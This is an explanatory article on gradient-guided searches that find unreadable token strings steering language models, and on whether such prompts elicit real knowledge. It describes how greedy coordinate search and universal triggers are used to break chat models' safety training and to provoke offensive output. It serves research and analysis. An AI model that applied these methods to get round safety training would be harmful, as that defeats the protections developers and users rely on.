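# Unnatural prompts: unreadable token strings that steer language models

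## What an unnatural prompt is

An unnatural prompt is text that gets a language model to produce a wanted output, even though no competent writer would have written it for that purpose. Language models are programs that continue text, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. It is usually a natural prompt, meaning a readable question or instruction that a person could have written, and people reword it to get better output. Around 2019, researchers began using search algorithms to find the wording instead. The algorithms returned strings that look like a corrupted file but make models recall facts, perform tasks or produce a chosen text.

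Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, give an example that is easy to keep in mind. They started from the request "Describe the star formation process." and collected 100 answers to it from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Then they searched for another prompt under which Vicuna would be likely to give those same answers. The search produced this:

> Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect

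Vicuna responds to this string much as it responds to the plain request. By the paper's measure, where zero means identical behaviour, the string's distance from the plain request is 4.4, compared with 16.3 for GPT-4's readable guess at the request.

### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens, which are word pieces, whole words or symbols. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the fixed list of tokens it can use is its vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction to the subject, the first round joins a and b, and the second joins ab to c. After many thousands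 of rounds, common words have their own tokens, while rare and misspelt words are split into fragments. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because their input contained chunks of the word rather than separate letters.

According to the same guide, a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, though some are smaller. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss. The tokenizer in the star example has 32,000, which allows roughly 10<sup>45</sup> different strings of ten tokens. A person would write hardly any of them. No computer could try them all, so a search algorithm tests only a tiny share, but the vocabulary itself doesn't restrict the search to readable strings.

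Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it in the model. The model learns these vectors during training, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The model looks up a token's embedding the same way whatever the neighbouring tokens are, so a string that looks broken to a person is still valid input, and the model computes with its embeddings as it would with any others.

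What the model computes is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with less for other words. Once "all" has joined the text, "the" gets 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. In general, for a prompt *p* and a continuation *c* of *m* tokens,

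$$P(c \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(c_i \mid p, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this number:

$$L(p) = -\log P(c \mid p).$$

The loss for "all the" is about 1.08 with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a continuation that the model is certain to produce has a loss of zero. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly has a loss per token equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.4 for 32,000 entries (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). Someone who searches for a prompt holds the model and the continuation fixed and changes *p* until the loss is low.

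The same arithmetic applies to the prompt itself, and this is where "unnatural" first gets a number. A model can score how probable the prompt is as a piece of text, which researchers call its fluency. Raw probability is awkward for comparisons, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one, and a long sensible paragraph can end up less probable than a short burst of nonsense. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

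$$\mathrm{PPL}(p) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(p_i \mid p_1, \dots, p_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicts the text, on average, about as well as if it had to pick among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that guesses evenly among all tokens has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared prompts for factual recall on two models from the OPT family, whose vocabulary has 50,265 entries. The prompts that people had written had average perplexities of 600 and 400 on the two models, while those that an algorithm had found averaged 40,900 and 30,300. The spread around these averages is wide, but typical machine-found prompts were not much easier for the models to predict than tokens drawn at random.

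One more quantity matters for the search. The gradient of the loss records, for each number in an embedding *e*, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that number changed a little. For a small change δ,

$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + \nabla L(e) \cdot \delta.$$

A token can only be swapped for another token, and a swap is usually a large change. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so it can help choose which swaps to try, but it can be wrong. Some researchers adjust the vectors directly instead of swapping tokens. The resulting "soft prompts" are not strings, so the term "unnatural prompt" does not cover them.

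### Two kinds of model, and what instruction tuning adds

The formulas above describe left-to-right models such as GPT, Claude and Llama, which predict each token from the ones before it. BERT, an older and smaller model, is a masked model. Developers train masked models by hiding some of the words in a sentence and having the model fill the gaps using the words on both sides. Masked models are useful for classifying text, but people don't use BERT to write essays.

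The distinction matters here because some early searches for unnatural prompts used masked models, where the tokens found by the search appear in the same text as the gap the model has to fill. In a left-to-right model, the whole prompt comes before the continuation. Perplexity is also harder to define for masked models. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a masked model's guesses about single gaps do not add up to one consistent probability for the whole text. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of "improbable" for a masked model such as BERT, whereas the term already has a clear meaning for a left-to-right model.

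A base model has only learned to predict text. Given the request about star formation, it could just as plausibly continue with a second exam question as with an answer. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on instructions paired with suitable responses, makes a model answer. Vicuna has had this training. Chat models like Vicuna also wrap the user's words in a fixed template. Melamed and colleagues left that template in place while they searched, so the garbled star string was always marked as a user's request.

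Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* that instruction tuning is not the only reason models can make sense of unnatural prompts. They used a search to garble simple school arithmetic problems, then gave them to two base models, which have had no instruction tuning, after eight worked examples in normal English. Mistral-7B solved 38% of the garbled problems, compared with 71% of the clean ones, and Llama-3-8B solved 42%, compared with 87%. Garbling the problems therefore cut each model's accuracy by about half.

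### Improbable, unreadable, irrelevant

The word "unnatural" has had more than one meaning in this literature. Kervadec and colleagues apply it to sequences that are extremely unlikely in English. Duan and colleagues apply it to strings that models can make sense of but people cannot. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) use the term *Spurious Prompts* for prompts in good English that steer the model despite having nothing to do with the task. These usages give three separate tests: a string is improbable if a model gives it a very low probability, unreadable if a human reader cannot make sense of it, and irrelevant if a reader understands it but sees no link to the task.

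Improbability is easier to measure than unreadability, but it is an imperfect substitute. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) built a search that favours prompts with low perplexity because these are potentially more readable. However, a model can assign low probability to an unusual surname or part number that people read easily, and high probability to a long row of dashes, after the first few, that means nothing to anybody. There is also no agreed cut-off for improbability. Nando Tezoh and colleagues avoid needing one by comparing each found prompt with the true question. They call a found prompt a pseudoprompt when it predicts the answer at least as well as the true question but has almost no fluency.

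Unreadability depends on the reader and comes in degrees. In the star string, anyone who reads English will pick out "of stars" and probably take "efect" for a misspelt "effect", so they can partly work out the topic but not the request. Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, went through a set of garbled prompts by hand and could tell fairly reliably which tokens mattered. But they could also see the model's continuation, which makes the task much easier than having only the prompt.

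A string can be irrelevant in this sense only if somebody can read it, so no string is both unreadable and irrelevant. Irrelevance also depends on the task. The sentence "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities" is natural in an argument about housing. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, put it where no competent writer would, between two sentences on other subjects in a task where the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first.

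A prompt is unnatural if it is effective for a task and is either unreadable or irrelevant to that task. An unnatural prompt that is unreadable is called a gibberish prompt. Gibberish prompts are usually improbable, but improbability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prompt to be unnatural.

| String | Improbable? | Unreadable? | Irrelevant? | Effective? | Unnatural prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
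| "waht leeds to nwe strs" | fairly | no | no | usually | no |
| "star formation process, describe, brief" | somewhat | no | no | usually | no |
| ten tokens drawn at random | very | yes | does not apply | no | no |
| the zoning sentence, in the inference task | no | no | yes | sometimes | yes, if it works |
| the garbled star string | very | mostly | does not apply | yes | yes, gibberish |

Improbability alone is not enough to identify an unnatural prompt. A model assigns low probability to the fragments in the question full of typos, yet people send such questions all the time. An algorithm that shortens prompts might well return the same words as the telegram-style prompt, but they would still be natural. The test is whether a competent writer could have produced the prompt for the task, and anyone who has used a search engine has written something like it.

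Random tokens fail on effectiveness. Any string shifts a model's probabilities a little, so "no effect" means no more effect than some baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues garbled short passages about invented entities and asked models questions about them. GPT-4o got 98% right with the clean passages, 88% with the versions that the search had garbled, and 61% when the passage's own words were shuffled and mixed with stray symbols. The search therefore added 27 percentage points over the shuffled passages, and the other 61 came from recognisable words left in the text.

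The zoning sentence is the reverse of the typo case. It is fluent and readable, but it counts as unnatural only because of where it appears.

### Why it matters that they work

On the larger of the two models Kervadec and colleagues tested, machine-found prompts retrieved the right fact 46.1% of the time, and human-written ones 28.8%. They call this paradoxical, because a model trained to reproduce the statistics of natural language should do best with natural language. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues take the star example as a sign that researchers still do not understand something fundamental about how models process language.

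They may be right, but their retelling overstates the example. In their version, models are more likely to provide information about star formation when given the garbled string than when given GPT-4's question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The distances in the original paper show only that the garbled string produces answers closer to those for one particular request than GPT-4's question does. GPT-4's question may well produce a good account of star formation that begins differently or stresses other things.

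If a string that means nothing to us can have the same effect on a model as a sentence, the model may never have been responding to the sentence's meaning. That would be important to know, because people instruct these models in sentences. But the string might carry more of the meaning than it seems to, in fragments that human readers skip over. Or its unreadability might mostly reflect the search that found it, which didn't favor readable text. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the effectiveness of such strings shows about the model.

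## How gradients guide the search for tokens

A prompt might look garbled because of the model or because of the search that found it, and telling which requires knowing how the search chooses tokens. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train models, doesn't work directly on text. It computes the gradient of the loss, moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This works well on soft prompts, whose vectors can take any value, but a text prompt must be made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 32,000 separate points in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. A small step from one of these points lands where there is no token, and rounding to the nearest token usually leads back to the starting point.

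### Estimating the effect of a swap

The way around this is to use the gradient to compare tokens instead of moving them. Suppose a prompt contains a token with embedding *e*, and a token with embedding *w* might do better in its place. The change in the embedding is then *w* − *e*. Write *g* for the gradient of the log-likelihood log *P*(*c* | *p*) with respect to *e*, which is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. The approximation for small changes gives

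$$\text{gain}(w) \approx (w - e) \cdot g.$$

A positive gain means that the wanted continuation becomes more probable.

Gradients reduce the computation needed to compare possible token swaps. The model runs forward once to compute the probability of the continuation and backward once to compute the gradient at every position in the prompt. One dot product per candidate token then estimates the gain from a swap, which is enough to rank the whole vocabulary at each position. Measuring the gains exactly would take a forward pass for every possible swap, or about 320,000 passes for a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000.

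A toy example with two-number embeddings shows how the estimate works and how it goes wrong. Suppose the current token's embedding is *e* = (1, 0) and the gradient of the log-likelihood there is *g* = (0.5, 2). The candidate (0, 1) differs from *e* by (−1, 1), so its estimated gain is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for (2, 0) and −2 for (1, −1). If the log-likelihood is curved so that the true gain is the estimate minus twice the square of the change in the second number, the true gain is −0.5 for (0, 1) and still 0.5 for (2, 0). The candidate with the highest estimate would therefore lower the log-likelihood, while (2, 0) would raise it.

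| Candidate *w* | *w* − *e* | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −2 | −4 |

The top-ranked token would make the prompt worse. The gradient at *e* is the same with or without the curve, so it can't be used to detect this. Most searches therefore run the model forward on each of the top *k* tokens and keep the one with the highest true gain. With *k* = 2, the search finds (2, 0) using two extra forward passes.

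### From flipped letters to whole prompts

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the estimate to fool a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. They looked for the letter swap with the largest estimated increase in the classifier's loss. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township changed the classifier's label from "world news" (57% confidence) to "science and technology" (95%). When one letter wasn't enough, they recomputed the gradient after each change and kept the ten most promising versions of the story, a technique called beam search. This fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Human readers sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals.

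Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews to fool a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. To preserve each sentence's meaning, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With these limits, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labeled correctly. Later methods mostly add new tokens to a text instead of editing its words, so they don't have to preserve the original words' meaning and can use almost any token that helps.

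HotFlip also has to start its search again for every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this among HotFlip's main drawbacks, since nothing learned from one example carries over to the next. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string that would work on any text. They put the same few tokens in front of a batch of inputs, averaged the gradient over the batch, and replaced the tokens one after another. The string began as "the the the" and, for one sentiment classifier, ended as "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

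Wallace and colleagues checked their candidate tokens with forward passes and found that checking more candidates at each position greatly improved the results. They also applied the search to GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, by replacing the classifier's loss with the probability of a set of target texts. This made the method a search for prompts, though they still aimed to expose a failure, in this case offensive output.

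In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same search to make a model perform well. They gave masked models a template for each task. For sentiment, the template held a review, a few tokens for the search to choose, and a gap for the model to fill. A word like "marvelous" in the gap counted as a positive verdict. For a given position, AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary by *w* · *g*, which gives the same order as the full estimate because *e* · *g* is the same for every candidate. It then runs the model with each of the top *k* tokens and keeps the best.

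Shin and colleagues drew the candidate tokens from one batch of training examples and tested them on another, which was likely to eliminate tokens that suited only the first batch. They then chose the prompt that did best on held-out data. For RoBERTa, a masked model related to BERT, the chosen prompt for sentiment was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". AutoPrompt's strings also beat human-written prompts on factual recall.

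Greedy coordinate search, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, became known through attacks on the safety training of chat models. It is a general method, however, and the target can be any text, such as "The kettle has just boiled." Each round has four steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, to get a gradient at every position in the prompt.
2. At each position, list the *k* tokens with the highest estimated gain.
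3. Draw tokens at random from these lists. Each draw gives a candidate prompt that differs from the current one in a single place.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

AutoPrompt chooses a token for one position before moving to the next. Greedy coordinate search instead compares replacements across positions in each round and makes the one that gives the lowest loss in the forward passes. Testing only a random sample of the candidates saves computation, since ten positions with *k* = 100 would give 1,000 candidates. In Melamed and colleagues' version, the best candidate replaces the current prompt without being compared with it, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

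This was the search that produced the star string, with the loss summed over all 100 of Vicuna's answers.

### Moving vectors and rounding them

Some researchers have kept gradient descent and tried to fix the rounding. One option is to finish training a soft prompt and then replace each vector with the nearest token, but Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, cite earlier work in which this ruined the prompt. Another is to round after every step. In the toy case, a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the vector from (1, 0) to (1.05, 0.2). The nearest token is still (1, 0), so rounding undoes the step, and the next step is identical. A step ten times as long would reach (1.5, 2), which rounds to (0, 1). Whether this method ever changes the token therefore depends on the step size.

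Wen and colleagues' algorithm, PEZ, keeps two versions of the prompt, one made of free vectors and the other of the tokens nearest to them. At each step, PEZ computes the gradient at the tokens but applies it to the free vectors. It rounds the free vectors to tokens only at the end, so small steps can add up. In the toy case, the free vector moves to (1.05, 0.2), then (1.1, 0.4), and so on, while the nearest token stays (1, 0) for six steps. At the seventh step, the vector reaches (1.35, 1.4) and the nearest token becomes (0, 1), so PEZ computes the next gradient there. On the curved version of the example, that gradient is (0.5, −2), which pushes the vector back towards where it came from.

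The idea comes from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, which posed the same rounding problem. It improved sentiment classification only slightly. With prompts for GPT-2 Large, PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy, against 87.6% for a simplified AutoPrompt that rounds at every step and 80.8% with no added prompt. A soft prompt reached 93.4%, and the gap of about five points roughly measures the accuracy these searches lost by being restricted to real tokens. On sorting news stories, PEZ beat the simplified AutoPrompt by about two points. Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find prompts for image generators.

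### Searching for the prompt and the output together

In all the methods so far, someone chooses the wanted output in advance. An auditor who is looking for unexpected behaviour may know only what kind of output to look for. For example, they might want to find French prompts that a model continues in English, without caring what the English text is. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built ARCA for this purpose. It changes the tokens of the prompt *x* and of the output *o* in turn, to maximise

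$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log P(o \mid x).$$

Here φ measures how well the pair fits the behaviour (French before, English after), and λ sets the weight on the model's probability of producing that output. The search stops when the pair scores well enough on φ and the model writes exactly *o* when it always picks the most probable next token. The second condition is certain to hold once *P*(*o* | *x*) is above one half, because every token in *o* then also has a probability above one half, so no other token can be more probable. In practice it often held at much lower probabilities.

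Unlike a prompt token, an output token has to be probable given the text before it, and the gradient at that token doesn't capture this. The gradient reflects how the token affects later ones, and that part is zero for the last output token because nothing follows it. ARCA computes the missing probability exactly, since a single forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at that position. It uses the gradient-based estimate only for the effect on later tokens.

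ARCA also averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token, because estimates from a single gradient get worse with distance. In the toy case, the gradient is (0.5, −2) at the token (0, 1) and (0.5, 2) at (2, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0), which correctly ranks (2, 0) first. A different random choice could still produce the wrong ranking, but averaging worked better in tests by Jones and colleagues. One prompt that ARCA found for GPT-2 was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which the model continues with "is of the poor".

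### Where the search gets stuck

All of these methods can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. Suppose the target text is about Los Angeles and the prompt contains "New York". One swap can produce "Los York" or "New Angeles", and if both are worse than "New York", a search that only accepts improvements will never reach "Los Angeles".

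How much the starting point matters seems to depend on the task. Wallace and colleagues restarted their search several times and ended with a similar loss each time, which suggests that many strings could work about equally well. Melamed and colleagues tried to match the full range of a model's answers to a particular request, which is a harder target, and the starting point mattered a great deal. For each of 100 requests, they ran greedy coordinate search once from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and once from GPT-4's readable guess at the request (a warm start). The warm start gave the closer match about 90% of the time.

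One request was to explain the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God". The cold-started search stopped at a string with a distance of 36.8 from the request. It missed a much better prompt, a plain question about the saying that GPT-4 guessed, which had a distance of 1.2. The warm-started search returned that question unchanged.

The cold start may also have failed because its string looks too short to hold both the saying and a request to explain it. These searches usually fix the number of tokens at the outset, and that number can matter a lot. In Wallace and colleagues' attack on the sentiment classifier, adding one word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, three words to 29%, and ten words to 13%. HotFlip could insert and delete letters, but it had to treat an insertion as a series of swaps, because every later letter in the word shifts by one. Melamed and colleagues suggest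 that future algorithms should change several tokens at once and vary the length during the search.

The searches can also take a lot of computation. Shin and colleagues needed two days on eight graphics processors to find their sentiment prompts, though that included trying out many settings. Wen and colleagues report that a PEZ run with only a handful of training examples takes about five minutes. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so these searches can't directly target GPT-4 or many other commercial models.

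The search works on a list of tokens, but a user types text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, if the vocabulary contains both "ab" and "abc", a search might settle on the tokens "ab" and "c". The tokenizer would turn the resulting text, "abc", into a single token with its own embedding. The model then receives a different prompt from the one the search tested, and the loss may be much higher. Gibberish is especially prone to this because it combines fragments in orders that the tokenizer would never produce. A search can avoid the problem by converting each candidate to text and back, and discarding any that change.

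### What the gradient contributes

Until recently, choosing among these methods was hard because each new one came with its own code and test conditions. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) puts 17 search algorithms into one open-source toolbox, where users can combine them with different models and losses. It leaves out methods that use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the prompts. Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to invent new search algorithms, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that the toolbox could be used for that too.

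They compared 14 of the algorithms on four open models, limiting each run to roughly the computation that one original run of greedy coordinate search takes. HotFlip ranked last by a clear margin, and PEZ and a similar method also ranked low. Greedy coordinate search had an average rank of about 4.5, and two of its variants did better. MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, averaged about 3.5. PAL, which makes small changes to how the search draws its candidates, averaged about 3. Average ranks had to differ by 1.48 to be statistically significant, so PAL's lead over greedy coordinate search is barely significant.

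RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so its shortlists are arbitrary and only the forward passes separate good candidates from bad ones. Its average rank of about 5 out of fourteen was surprisingly close to that of greedy coordinate search, which uses a real gradient. This may partly be because RAL skips the backward pass and can use that computation to check more candidates. The fairest comparison is with PAL, which differs only in using the gradient and ranked about two places higher. HotFlip chooses its swaps by estimated gain without checking them against the true loss, and it came last, which also suggests that these checks matter.

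This comparison tested attacks on safety training, and models may resist those targets in ways they don't resist a harmless sentence. However, the ranking depended only on how far each algorithm lowered the loss on a fixed text. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on models that turn text into vectors for search engines and found nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

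## Eliciting knowledge: what the model supplies and what the prompt supplies

A gradient-guided search can find a prompt that makes a model produce almost any target text, so a correct answer to an optimised prompt doesn't show that the model already held the information. If the prompt is "Dante was born in Florence. Dante was born in", most models will continue with "Florence", whatever they learned about Dante in training. A prompt elicits knowledge only if the information in the answer comes from the model, not the prompt. The prompt still has to supply the question, and in a gibberish prompt it is hard to tell which tokens specify the question and which supply the answer.

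### Factual recall with AutoPrompt

The usual test of factual recall is LAMA, a benchmark built from several collections of facts and introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. The part that later studies use most has 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Each relation has a hand-written template, such as "[X] was born in ___", where X stands for the subject and the model fills the blank. An answer is correct if the model's most probable token is the right one, so LAMA includes only facts with one-token answers. Petroni and colleagues regarded the score as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, since a better template might elicit more.

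Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to search for better templates. Each prompt consisted of the subject, five or seven trigger tokens chosen by the search, and the blank. The trigger tokens were the same for every subject in a relation. For the search, they collected up to 1,000 facts per relation that do not appear in LAMA. They also barred the search from using proper nouns or any word that was an answer in the training facts, because a prompt could otherwise gain an unfair advantage by containing common answers.

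BERT answered 43.3% of LAMA correctly with seven trigger tokens, compared with 31.1% with the hand-written templates and 34.1% with the best single prompts that other researchers mined from Wikipedia or produced by paraphrasing. For the musical instrument played by Hall Overton, the prompt was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___". Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

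The AutoPrompt paper also tested BERT with a sentence stating the fact placed before the subject. With AutoPrompt's tokens, BERT then got 90.7% of the answers right. The researchers then falsified the sentences, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and searched for new prompts. Only 56.4% of BERT's answers matched the falsified sentences, while a system trained to extract facts from text scored about 58% with both the true and the falsified sentences. BERT must have relied on something other than the supplied sentence for many of its answers.

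On sentiment analysis, AutoPrompt raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with a hand-written prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. The trigger tokens account for only part of these gains. The hand-written prompt used one word for each verdict, "fantastic" or "terrible", while Shin and colleagues used training data to pick several. Going from one word to three added about five points for BERT and ten for RoBERTa.

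They also tested natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a balanced set, where always giving the same answer scores 33.3%, BERT reached 55.4% and RoBERTa 69.3%. The models must therefore have used the sentences, but they may not have needed much of their meaning. One example pairs "Two dogs are wrestling and hugging" with "There is no dog wrestling and hugging", in which "no" strongly hints at contradiction. Both models were most precise on contradictions. On two other datasets, one for inference and one for spotting paraphrases, neither AutoPrompt nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance.

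### Guessing the usual answer

Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on OPT-1.3b, a left-to-right model, and report that this prompt retrieves the continent of a place better than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]":

> [X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]

Y marks where the model writes its answer. Antarctica is the correct answer to 72% of LAMA's continent questions, which makes the result less surprising. A prompt that made the model output "Antarctica" every time would score 72% without any knowledge of geography, and this prompt contains the word. Shin and colleagues' ban on answer words would have kept it out.

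The general objection is that an optimised prompt may carry information about which answers are common. Keeping the training facts separate from the test facts doesn't prevent this, because both sets have similar distributions of answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how far such information goes without any language model. Giving the most common answer in the training facts for each relation scored 17.3% on LAMA. They then used a Naive Bayes classifier, which ranks each possible answer *o* for a relation *r* by

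$$P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(o \mid w_i),$$

where the *w<sub>i</sub>* are the tokens in the subject's name and the probabilities come from counts in the training facts. This scored 24.6%. It could work out that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Zhong and colleagues then checked whether prompts exploit these patterns. They searched for prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which holds no facts, so any correct answers had to come from the training facts via the prompt. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which finds soft prompts, still got about 20% right. AutoPrompt got 0%. Kervadec and colleagues found nearly the same when they ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b.

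AutoPrompt's prompts may still supply answers despite that zero, because a token search has very little to work with in a random network. When Zhong and colleagues randomised only the embeddings, AutoPrompt found a prompt that got 57.5% of the continent questions right, every time with "Antarctica". On the trained BERT, the prompts that Shin and colleagues had published for six of the relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The one for occupations, "supporters studied politicians musician turned", makes BERT answer "politician", and it was allowed because the ban on answer words didn't cover the plural.

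### How much of the gain survives

To estimate what remains, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes gets it right, or if BERT does after its weights or embeddings are randomised and it is trained on the training facts. All other facts are hard. The table gives the normal BERT's percentage of correct answers, averaged over the relations. AutoPrompt's overall score is slightly lower than the one above because the table uses the five-token prompts.

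| Facts | Hand-written | Mined | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates is 11.1 points on all facts but only 2.4 points on the hard ones. In some relations, the lead disappears on hard facts. For the position an athlete plays, AutoPrompt raised the score from 0.5% to 41.7% entirely by getting the model to answer "midfielder", and both kinds of prompt scored zero on the hard ones.

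Even the 2.4 points depend heavily on one bad template. The hand-written template for citizenship was "[X] is ___ citizen", which needs a word like "Norwegian", but LAMA's answer is "Norway", so the template scored 0%. AutoPrompt scored 43.1% on the hard citizenship facts. Since the average covers 41 relations, citizenship alone contributes about 1.1 of the 2.4 points. BERT does seem to hold these facts, so this is legitimate elicitation, but any competent rewording might have elicited them too, as the mined prompts already scored 31.9%.

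The split between easy and hard facts only roughly separates what BERT knows from what the prompt supplies. BERT may well hold many of the easy facts, such as who makes the Porsche Cayenne, even though a classifier could guess them. On the hard facts, a prompt that favours common answers loses points it might otherwise have won. Asked where Snowdon is, BERT answered "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt's tokens. With the hand-written template it answered "Wales", which is true but was counted as an error because the expected answer in LAMA was a continent. Zhong and colleagues point out that their method can't show how the model arrived at any particular answer. Still, most of AutoPrompt's gain on LAMA is on facts that one could guess from the training data, so the gain is weak evidence that BERT holds more facts than the hand-written templates revealed.

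Hand-written prompts have a similar problem. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations, in which each possible answer to a relation appears equally often. With hand-written templates, the larger version of BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new set. Its answers hardly changed to fit the new facts. The five most common correct answers per relation covered only 7.8% of the new set, but the model's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions. Part of the drop may be because an even spread includes more obscure answers, which a model is less likely to have learned.

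Cao and colleagues also tested prompts with the subject hidden, such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's answers to these prompts correlated strongly with its answers to the full prompts. Prompts scored higher when their subject-free answers more closely matched LAMA's distribution of answers. As a result, a prompt that asks the wrong question can outscore one that asks the right question. For the place where someone worked, "[X] was born in ___" scored 40.3%, while "[X] used to work in ___" scored 11.0%.

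### An information budget

A prompt's length limits how much information it can supply. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 32,000 bits, or about 15, so a prompt of ten tokens conveys at most about 150. Natural prompts convey less, since each word is partly predictable from the others.

This limit does not stop a prompt from supplying a one-word answer. Naming a one-token answer takes at most 15 bits, and a ten-token prompt has room for ten such answers. An optimised prompt that produces one correct word is therefore very poor evidence that the model held the fact.

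Suppose instead that one prompt has to work for all 1,000 facts in a relation, and that the answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. Specifying each answer takes log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, so specifying all of them takes about 6,600. Five trigger tokens carry at most 75 bits, enough for only eleven answers. But they can easily convey a rule such as "say Antarctica" or "repeat the company name in the product", the kind of regularity that Zhong and colleagues found.

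For a long passage, the budget can show that the model must have supplied most of the text. A model that has never seen a passage of *n* tokens, and predicts it with perplexity PPL, needs about

$$n \log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

more bits to reproduce it exactly. With 500 tokens and a perplexity of 20, that is about 2,160 bits. If a ten-token prompt makes some other model write the passage word for word, the prompt can have supplied at most 150 of them. Knowledge of English doesn't explain the rest, because the perplexity already allows for it. The other model has almost certainly seen the passage, or something very close to it. On the other hand, a prompt telling a model to count to 1,000 also produces a long text, but one so predictable that it needs hardly any bits.

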